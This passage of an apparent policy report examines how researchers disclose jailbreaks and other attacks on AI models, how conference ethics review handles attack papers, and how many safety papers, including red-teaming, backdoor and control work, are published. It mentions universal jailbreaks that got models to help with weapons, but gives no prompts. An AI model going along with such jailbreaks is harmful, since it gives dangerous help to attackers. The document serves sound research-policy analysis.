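The first flaw is easy to deal with. If the researchers warn the company on Monday and it repairs the filter on Tuesday, they can publish on Wednesday without giving attackers a method that works against that chatbot. Other companies can then check their own filters for the same mistake.

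People disagree about what it would mean to fix a jailbreak. MLCommons, an organisation that develops industry benchmarks for AI, says developers cannot completely prevent jailbreaks but can reduce how often they happen and how much harm they do. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

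Both sides can be partly right. A developer may be able to block a reported jailbreak quickly without fixing the weakness that made it possible. In that case, it would make sense for researchers to withhold the working prompts until the developer has blocked them, but to publish the general weakness without waiting for a complete fix. Publishing even the general method carries some risk if readers can easily produce new prompts from it.

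Secrecy is also less valuable if attackers can find jailbreaks easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The research combined simple techniques that were already public. A determined attacker might well have found some of these jailbreaks without help, though a less capable one would still benefit from a finished list.

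When a model's parameters have been released, the value of publishing an attack depends on who runs the model. A hospital that uses a downloaded model to read scans needs to know about an attack that could make the model miss a tumour, so that it can add checks or switch models. A criminal who has downloaded a language model has no wish to repair it, but can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. A newly published jailbreak may therefore add little to the risk created by releasing the parameters.

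### Questions from 2018

In 2018, a group of researchers studying malicious uses of AI asked whether computer security's customs for disclosing flaws would extend to AI. They asked whom researchers should notify, how much notice they should give, and how institutions could make sure someone acted on a report. They also asked what would count as a patch, and whether companies or outside organisations should pay people who reported flaws.

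Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both offer to pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal flaws without the company's consent, even after the flaws are fixed. Under these programmes, researchers know whom to notify but not when they may publish.

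Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its reporting channel for one model, Claude Fable 5, doesn't pay researchers, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may inform other affected companies, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its ability to help with cyberattacks.

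Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, though SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers also do not always try to contact providers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of research on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, identified three papers whose researchers had contacted the model's provider.

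There is still no standard notice period for jailbreaks, and outside organisations have not taken on the role that the 2018 group imagined for them. In July 2026, however, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it an early step that depends on developers' cooperation.

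The 2018 group also asked whether people should assume that AI systems are vulnerable, which might make private warnings unnecessary. That assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks, but private warnings can still help because very few people may know a specific prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, and a warning gives the developer a chance to block it.

### Proposals for change

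Under the most ambitious proposals, someone would assess a paper's risks before it becomes public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which drew on two workshops held with the Partnership on AI, suggested that panels of outside experts could help set an acceptable level of risk. Reviewers would demand more of papers they considered riskier. The institute also wanted a record of papers rejected as too dangerous, with their subfields and authors' institutions, partly so that others could check for discrimination.

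A panel would need to predict which findings will cause harm, which may be impossible. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) summarises this objection from Marchant and Pope, who also argued that governments cannot enforce a ban on a line of research internationally and might misuse one for parochial interests. Attack papers are easier to assess than most because they usually demonstrate the harmful use. But a panel at NeurIPS would still act too late if the authors had already posted a preprint, so universities and companies would have to review the work before its release.

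The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also proposed that researchers publish their expected results, including the likely effects on society, before they begin a project. This would encourage them to think about harm while they could still change their plans. Research on attacks would make this hard, since researchers looking for flaws often don't know what they will find. The institute warned that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research.

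Staged release is a less drastic option, in which researchers publish their main results and hold back the most dangerous details, at least for a time. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI agents and software flaws, leaves private targets, exploit instructions and patches out of its public release while disclosure is pending. The release includes anonymised outcomes and lets others reproduce the aggregate analyses, but the omissions limit their ability to rerun the experiments.

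The loss from withholding an attack's code is easier to justify if it is temporary. Competent attackers can rewrite the code from a detailed paper, so withholding it mainly stops people with little expertise. The case for withholding code is therefore strongest when many such people would want to use the attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would assess reports against a common standard, warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and keep the details confidential for a limited time. Afterwards it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people report and how long fixes take.

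With a clearinghouse, a student who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could make one report instead of negotiating with each company, and no company could permanently stop the student from publishing. But the clearinghouse would work only if developers took part, and they may not want a record of a known flaw that a plaintiff could later use to prove negligence. Its collection of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves.

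Governments could impose stricter controls on the most dangerous work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares such controls with the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, for example, would stay unpublished and run only in isolated test environments. Such controls could cover too much, however. Critics say export controls on hacking software have obstructed ordinary security work, including international programmes that pay people for finding flaws.

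There are also ways to help defenders without restricting publication. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field should reward defense research more. In cybersecurity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders struggle to adopt AI tools in critical sectors because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

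### What researchers think

In a survey published in 2021, a strong majority of machine-learning researchers thought that institutions in their field should assess the potential harms of work before it is published. The respondents trusted scientific organisations highly but most Western technology companies only moderately, so their support might well depend on who did the reviewing. They could also support this assessment without wanting the institutions to be able to stop a paper. The survey predates the commercial chatbots that are now common targets for jailbreaks, and its results may no longer describe the field.

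Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people working on language processing between April and June 2022. They found that 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, and another 22.7% tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, most of them in Europe or North America, so these percentages are a rough guide at best. People already interested in dual use may also have been more willing to finish the survey.

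O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, respondents most often gave answers about malicious use (10.6%). Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

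O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about review before publication, so their survey does not update the 2021 result. They found that most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the questionnaire did not define. Someone who wants this could still favour delaying an attack paper while a company repairs its chatbot, but the delay would protect fewer people if "open source" includes releasing the parameters.

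## How consistent decisions and ethics flags are, and whether authors act on flags

NeurIPS has reported only a few rejections on ethical grounds since it introduced ethics review in 2020. It rejects many more papers by chance, because two groups of reviewers often disagree about the same submission.

### Flags and rejections since 2020

In the first year, the organisers sent a flagged paper to ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. According to Prunkl and colleagues, thirteen papers met both criteria, and the program chairs rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. The chairs, quoted on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), said that some authors had to discuss risks and remedies more clearly in their broader impact section, while others had to change the submission itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

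In 2021 NeurIPS arranged ethics reviews for flagged papers regardless of their chances of acceptance, so that their authors could learn from the advice. Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 main-track submissions. Bengio and colleagues report that the chairs conditionally accepted eight of these and that all eight were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

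The flag count for 2021 covers the main track, while those for later years include the datasets track.

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Main-track flags for privacy and security | Outcomes NeurIPS reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 4 rejections and 7 conditional acceptances among 13 papers |
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | 51 | 1 rejection and 8 conditional acceptances |
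| 2022 | 474 | 4.37% | 63 | 4 datasets papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.77% | 91 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.48% | Not reported | Not reported |

The flag counts for 2022 and 2023 come from a blog post by NeurIPS (2023), and those for 2024 come from a fact sheet by NeurIPS (2024). NeurIPS (2025) gave the number of ethics reviewers for 2025, which had risen from 377 to 641, but not the number of flags.

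The 2022 figures are uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 flagged papers that year, 26 more than the organisers reported a year later. It also reports that 31 of 81 flagged papers in the datasets track had a confirmed ethical problem. The problem was minor in two cases, serious in 25, and severe enough in four for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

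The organisers took the lower flag rate in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The rate rose to its highest level the next year, which by the same reasoning would suggest the opposite. Neither change is good evidence about authors, because the rate also depends on how readily reviewers flag papers.

The increase in privacy and security flags, from 63 to 91, also has a dull explanation. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without choosing a category, and 80 of the 362 flagged main-track papers had none. In 2023 the form required one. If we leave out those 80 papers, privacy and security accounted for 22% of flagged main-track papers in 2022 and 23% in 2023. (NeurIPS gave the second figure as 25.1%, apparently because it divided by the previous year's total.)

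These counts are also a poor measure of how often reviewers flagged attack papers. The review form gave consent as its example of a privacy and security issue, so the category includes papers that used personal data without permission. A reviewer worried about a new attack could instead have chosen "inappropriate potential applications", which had 52 flags in 2021.

Language-processing conferences, too, rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe 391 flagged papers, of which the ethics chairs thought 75 needed a full ethics review. The committee recommended rejecting four.

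NeurIPS reports in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that when it rejected papers on ethical grounds, it gave authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. A co-author's negligent reviewing can put a paper at greater risk than an ethical problem. According to NeurIPS's account of its 2025 review, the program chairs reversed decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, compared with five ethical rejections reported for the main track in 2020 and 2021 combined.

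### The same papers before two committees

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the 2021 program chairs tested how much a decision depended on which reviewers a paper happened to get. They chose 10% of submissions at random, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split them at random into two committees. Each committee reviewed its own copy without knowing that another existed. The submitting authors learned of the experiment just before they received their reviews, and the program chairs asked them to respond to each committee separately.

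After early withdrawals and rejections for breaking the submission rules, 882 duplicated papers remained. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462. They disagreed about 203, or 23%. Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the reviews, and the chairs counted these as agreements.

Some disagreement is inevitable, so the chairs compared the result with a lottery in which each committee accepts every paper with the same probability *p*. The chance that exactly one committee accepts a given paper is then 2*p*(1 − *p*). The two committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, which gives a 35.1% chance of disagreement. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

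The program chairs of 2014 had run a smaller version of the experiment, and its results were very similar.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

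If NeurIPS had repeated its review with new committees, about half the accepted papers would have been rejected. Most rejected papers would have been rejected again, mainly because NeurIPS rejects many more papers than it accepts.

Many of the disagreements were over papers that could reasonably have gone either way. The chairs later showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's discussion and asked what they thought. Of those who answered, 48% called the paper borderline, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee had been right. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if we count close calls as agreement, based on area chairs' notes about which decisions could change. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two came to opposite conclusions. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or a closely related earlier paper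 that the other had missed.

Being stricter would not have made the decisions more consistent. One committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or another distinction and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on three. The chairs found that decisions about this top group were only 8% better than a lottery.

Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, and in 50 cases they answered only the committee with the higher average score. This may have distorted the results somewhat, and may explain why duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate from each committee than other papers did.

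In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence re-examined data from the 2014 experiment, which they had run as program chairs. They concluded that the inconsistency came from subjective differences in what reviewers value. They also traced the later history of 680 rejected papers. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, more than a third of the rejected papers were later published in other high-quality venues.

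Neither experiment has separate results for papers on attacks. Decisions on these papers may be more consistent than average, since a reviewer can check whether an attack succeeded, or less consistent, since reviewers can disagree about whether breaking a system teaches anything. But unless attack papers are very unusual, a team whose jailbreak paper is rejected by NeurIPS has learned little about whether the jailbreak is important, and has a fair chance of acceptance elsewhere.

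The assignment of reviewers influenced the 2021 programme far more than the ethics process did. If two committees would have disagreed on 23% of the papers still under review that year, that is about 2,000 papers, while the chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. This should discourage anyone who hoped the conference would stop dangerous attacks from being published.

The experiment cannot show how acceptance affects what happens to a paper afterwards. The chairs accepted disputed papers unless one committee had found a fatal flaw, so nearly all of them were in the programme, leaving no group of similar papers rejected by chance to compare them with.

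The 2021 measurement also comes from a smaller conference, as submissions have more than doubled since. Between 2014 and 2021, submissions grew more than fivefold with no obvious change in consistency, although many researchers had complained that reviewing was getting worse. In their account of the 2025 review, the NeurIPS chairs argued that growth adds noise because they have to recruit less experienced area chairs and new subjects attract papers before there are enough reviewers who know them. They may be right, but they offered no measurement like the one from 2021.

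### Two committees and their ethics flags

The duplicated papers also let the chairs compare ethics flags. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers received flags from both.

If the two sets had flagged papers independently and at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers, and an overlap of three or more would have happened only about 2% of the time. So the flags probably reflect something in the papers. But the agreement is weak. Of the 42 papers flagged at least once, 39 were flagged by only one set.

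If the committees had flagged papers at random at these rates, they would have disagreed about 44 times. They disagreed 39 times, or 11% less often. On decisions to accept or reject, they disagreed 35% less often than they would have by chance.

The two committees flagged only three of the same papers, so these numbers are very rough. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 34%. The sample supports the conclusion that a second committee would usually not repeat a flag. We cannot use it to estimate how much more likely a flag is for a paper with a serious problem than for one with a trivial problem. It also has too few flags to support conclusions about attack papers alone, since at the 2021 rate only four or five of the 23 would have been for privacy and security of any kind.

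Reviewers also rarely agreed on ethics flags across the full 2021 conference, where Bengio and colleagues found that only one reviewer had flagged the paper in 97% of flagged cases, although nearly every submission had at least three reviewers. NeurIPS assigned two specialist ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. The published percentages imply that both found no problem in about 35% of cases, both found a problem in 39%, and they disagreed in the remaining 26%.

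Some flags had nothing to do with ethics. Reviewers flagged papers for badly presented results or for suspected plagiarism, which NeurIPS handles separately. Luccioni and colleagues counted 115 main-track papers from 2022 that had a flag but no category. The ethics chairs had to read all 115 to work out what the concern might have been, and they found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Alikhani and Prabhakaran complained that language-processing reviewers make similar mistakes, flagging papers for lacking an ethics section that authors were not obliged to write.

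The opposite mistake, failing to flag a real problem, is harder to count. In 2021 and 2022 the organisers searched submissions for words that might reveal problems reviewers had missed. They described searching for withdrawn datasets, surveillance and the generation of faces or voices. They did not mention searching for attacks on commercial systems, even though undisclosed attacks had been among the common problems in 2021. If no reviewer noticed that an attack paper's authors had warned nobody, the paper could avoid an ethics review.

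Flagged papers did worse than submissions overall in 2021. NeurIPS accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% overall, and authors withdrew 29%, compared with 20% overall. But reviewers sometimes flagged papers because they disliked them, and those papers would have scored poorly anyway, so these figures don't show that flags keep papers out.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics reviewers mostly advised authors on what to discuss in their papers. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the reviews and removing material in only six. In about half the reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in about a quarter they asked for steps to reduce it.

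Several reviews concerned attacks. One ethics reviewer wrote that a paper on a privacy attack should ideally have come with a defence, but was willing to accept a fuller discussion of possible protections. Another recommended removing an example attack from a paper. In the author response for a paper on extracting models, the researchers agreed that the dangers were real and promised to discuss them and suggest ways to mitigate such attacks. These responses are close to what the NeurIPS rules ask for. Only removing the example would have withheld anything from an attacker, and even that might not have mattered if the paper still explained the method.

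Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. This group was unusually cooperative. All but a few of the papers had been accepted, and authors replied to only 31% of all the ethics reviews submitted that year. Liu and colleagues also point out that NeurIPS verified the recommended changes before acceptance only when acceptance was conditional on them, so other papers could be accepted without the changes their authors had promised.

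NeurIPS required broader impact statements in 2020. For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and judged that 90% of authors had made some attempt to write one. The statements averaged 169 words, ranging from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Words like "positive" appeared more often than words like "negative". In the theory category, where authors often had no particular application in mind, a quarter effectively declined to write a statement.

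The next year NeurIPS made the discussion optional and asked authors to concentrate on harms. Liu and colleagues then found a discussion of societal impact in only 33% of accepted papers. In a random sample of 231 of these passages, 14% mentioned malicious users, often as if misuse were beyond the authors' control. Authors proposed a remedy in 11% and had carried one out in 2%. The drop from 90% to 33% is partly due to different counting methods, because the first figure includes very short attempts and the second depends on a search for certain phrases. Still, authors clearly wrote much less about the consequences of their work when they no longer had to. Requiring a statement can get authors to write one, but the small number of remedies suggests that it rarely gets them to do further technical work.

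### What authors changed after rejection

A more demanding test is whether authors act on a concern when the reviewers who raised it can no longer affect the outcome. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged. It used ICLR because the conference publishes every submission and its reviews, including the reviews of rejected papers, which NeurIPS and ICML usually keep private.

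The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged submissions. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year for which they had flags, to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR had rejected 1,857 of the flagged papers or their authors had withdrawn them. The researchers searched a public index of scholarly work for later versions of these papers, using authors' names and key terms as well as titles because authors often rename a paper before resubmitting it. They read the 601 best matches and confirmed that 446 were resubmissions of the same project.

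For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83% of the resubmissions, authors had changed nothing relevant or mainly the wording, such as by adding passages about harms or limitations or by weakening claims. In the other 17%, they had changed methods (the data, models, evaluations or experimental design) or procedures (such as consent, oversight and who could get access to the data or model). For instance, some added a safety evaluation, removed details that identified people, or restricted the release of data.

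The researchers then read the complete review histories of 25 papers, which they chose to cover different outcomes. Eleven showed apparent changes to the research, eight showed none, and in six the relevant practice had existed before the flag. Because of how the papers were selected, these proportions don't show how common each outcome is. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded some points, but left the concessions out of the later version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer most concerned about ethics gave the paper a higher score than the others did.

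The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One described the changes between versions as mostly new tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially alone, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third thought some of the reviewers' concerns were fair but saw the main objection as one of presentation. This author's team cut part of the paper, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The team did a great deal of work to fix what the author considered a presentation problem, which suggests that authors and researchers may draw the line between editing and research differently.

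### Whether the flag made the difference

Nishi and colleagues conclude that flags often change how authors describe their research without redirecting it. Their figures fit this conclusion but cannot show how much effect flags have.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group of unflagged papers. Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and a new version might include a safety evaluation because a technical reviewer wanted more experiments. If 15% of similar unflagged papers also made such changes, the flags would account for only about two percentage points of the 17%. If only 2% did, the flags would account for about 15. The researchers could estimate the unflagged rate by matching each flagged paper with an unflagged one on the same subject and with similar scores, then checking for the same kinds of change.

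Some of the flags were probably mistaken. If about 35% were unfounded, as the agreement between ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 suggests, then about 156 of the 446 papers had no problem to fix. Even if all 76 papers whose authors changed their methods or procedures were among the other 290, they would make up only 26% of the papers with a real problem, compared with 17% of all 446. Many authors who changed nothing would also have responded sensibly.

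The study also leaves out two groups of papers. The first is rejected and withdrawn papers with no resubmission that the search could find. The 446 papers are only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn ones. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of a flag, which is a stronger response than any in the table, so the true effect could be larger. The second group is the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Their authors had the best reason to satisfy reviewers, but the study did not compare their submissions with the final versions.

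Four researchers classified the papers and met regularly to stay consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed. Deciding whether a change is "mainly" one of wording requires judgement, especially when authors report a safeguard they may already have had.

The results apply even less directly to attack papers. All the papers came from ICLR, and security was one concern among six categories. The researchers did not break down the 446 results by category, and only six of the 25 review histories concerned privacy, security or safety. The most useful response to a flag on an attack paper might be to email the company whose model it attacks. That could matter much more than a new experiment, but it might add only one sentence to the paper, or none.

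Authors probably face the same incentives at ICLR and NeurIPS because the two procedures are similar. At both, authors want a good score during the discussion and lose that reason to compromise once the decision is final. Nobody has shown that the 83% figure would be the same at NeurIPS, where rejected papers are usually private and an outsider could not use ICLR's method.

### Carrying a flag to the next conference

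Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially tell the new conference about any earlier ethics flag. They would give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the issue. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not learn where the paper had been rejected or see its earlier scores and reviews. The new conference would not have to follow the earlier judgement.

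In the consistency experiment, a second committee repeated a flag only about 13% of the time. At that rate, most authors can expect a concern to disappear when they submit elsewhere, whether or not they have dealt with it. Suppose a reviewer notices that a team submitting a jailbreak paper never contacted the developer. Under the present system, the team can submit the same paper a few months later and will probably not hear about the problem again. Under the proposal, someone would ask whether the team had dealt with it.

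The same noise is also the main argument against carrying flags over. A mistaken flag that would otherwise have disappeared would follow the authors from conference to conference. They would have to dispute it each time, and an ethics reviewer would have to read the paper each time. Conferences could reduce this work by carrying over only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

The workload could be considerable. ICLR reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026. If three quarters of these were rejected or withdrawn, as in the study as a whole, and half of those went on to NeurIPS, it would have about 410 more cases, equal to more than 40% of the number its own reviewers flagged in 2024. Ethics reviewers already had about five reviews each that year, if every flagged paper received two.

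Conferences would also struggle to enforce the rule. NeurIPS could look up an old ICLR submission, though it might be harder to find if the authors had changed the title. ICLR usually could not look up a rejected NeurIPS paper, so the conferences would have to share confidential records or trust authors to report their own flags. Authors who wanted to avoid the question could send the paper to a venue outside the arrangement or leave it on arXiv. The proposal would therefore work best on authors who care about publishing at a large conference.

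Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review the ethics of projects early and to require this review before a full paper can be submitted. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) similarly argues for starting review before researchers have settled on their data, models and evaluations, and presents a review board to do this. The main obstacle would be a shortage of reviewers. NeurIPS had 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025 and 641 ethics reviewers. If every project needed one early review, each reviewer would have had about 34, while NeurIPS asks for at most five in its 2026 call.

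Asking researchers about risks early does not guarantee useful answers either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Most listed relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt they lacked the expertise.

A narrower early review might suit research on attacks better. A team usually knows which systems it intends to test, even though it cannot yet describe the flaws it might find. Before starting, it could say whom it would warn and how long it would wait before publishing. A reviewer could check this plan in a few minutes without predicting what the team would discover.

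## Counts of accepted safety and security papers

Reviewers raise ethics flags on few submissions, so any influence NeurIPS has on research on attacks probably comes mainly from ordinary acceptance decisions. Two projects from 2026 counted accepted papers on AI safety, a category that includes many papers on attacking language models. Both found that safety's share of accepted papers has grown more than tenfold since 2020.

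### How the two projects counted

A public tracker of AI safety research draws on 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class and assigned each to a subfield.

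Silva and Serena Oduro covered 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences plus the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. A model screened every title and abstract, keeping borderline papers, and found 3,172 safety candidates. A second model with longer instructions then reviewed the candidates and dropped those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

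| Year | Safety papers in the tracker | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers in Silva | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | Not covered | Not covered |

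Some of the increase comes from the growth of the conferences. In the tracker, safety papers increased 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while all accepted papers increased about 4.4-fold. The share of accepted papers that were about safety therefore grew about 25-fold.

The two sets of shares are very close, but they are not independent evidence. Both projects used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

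Silva checked a sample of the labels with a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should pass the first screen for safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time at the second stage, but most papers pass that stage, so the models would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then judged 34 papers on which the models had disagreed at the second stage, and agreed with the study's own model on 29. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could hardly explain the rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

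### Which attacks count as safety

Silva counts a paper as safety only if it concerns very capable AI systems and deals with understanding how they work, making them do what people intend, or preventing misuse, catastrophes or a loss of human control. The study classifies an attack on a language model as safety, but an adversarial example that fools an ordinary image classifier as reliability. It classifies extracting training data from a large language model as safety, and training a model in a way that protects privacy as ethics.

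The next table compares the sizes of some subfields. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and safeguards are defences such as filters. Control is the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to sabotage its overseers. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it.

| Subfield | Tracker: 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva: 10 conferences, 2020–2025 |
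| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |

The projects divide papers differently between adversarial robustness and red-teaming, but the two subfields together make up 25% of safety papers in both counts.

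The two counts also differ for the early 2020s. According to the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, research on understanding models already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, while robustness, safeguards, alignment training and several related subfields together made up 18%.

The most likely reason is the treatment of image classifiers, which were the usual target of adversarial examples before chatbots became common. Silva excludes robustness work on them but includes interpretability work even on toy models. The tracker's makers probably included more of the older robustness papers, although they call the boundary fuzzy. The counts are also small. The 56% is 19 of 34 papers, and the tracker has only 26 safety papers for all of 2020, so a few borderline decisions could change which subfield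 led.

Both counts leave out most of the older research on attacks. *SoK* (2025), which reviews how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors (hidden faults that an attacker plants in a model), lists 24 backdoor papers from 2022. Of these, 16 appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, including ten at NeurIPS. If the tracker had included all 16, backdoor papers would make up a third of its 48 safety papers that year.

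The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial machine learning that reached 13,697 entries. Waseda University hosts a continuation, which uses a program trained on Carlini's list to find similar preprints. It found 2,806 between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026. The tracker has 584 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming across all years. Waseda's list includes preprints that no conference accepted, and the program must make some mistakes, but neither is likely to explain most of the gap.

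*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a broader definition of safety that includes robustness to accidental problems, such as noisy data. It reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by a search that ended in November 2023. Robustness to accidental problems was the largest group, while attacks were only the sixth most common of the eight kinds of risk. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety under a similarly broad definition, Silva's first screen classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

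Silva also recorded, separately from the subfields, how many papers design an attack, which may be a more useful figure for research on attacks. About 21% of the confirmed safety papers (roughly 470) and 3.5% of the ethics papers (roughly 150) do so. Some of these roughly 620 papers also contain a defence, because a paper can have several methods. The count still omits most attacks on image classifiers.

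### Who writes the papers

The tracker's makers also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection.

MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, seemed to have led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the model credited organisations other than companies too readily. The companies' counts are much higher if they include every paper with an affiliated co-author, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and no other philanthropic funder in more than ten.

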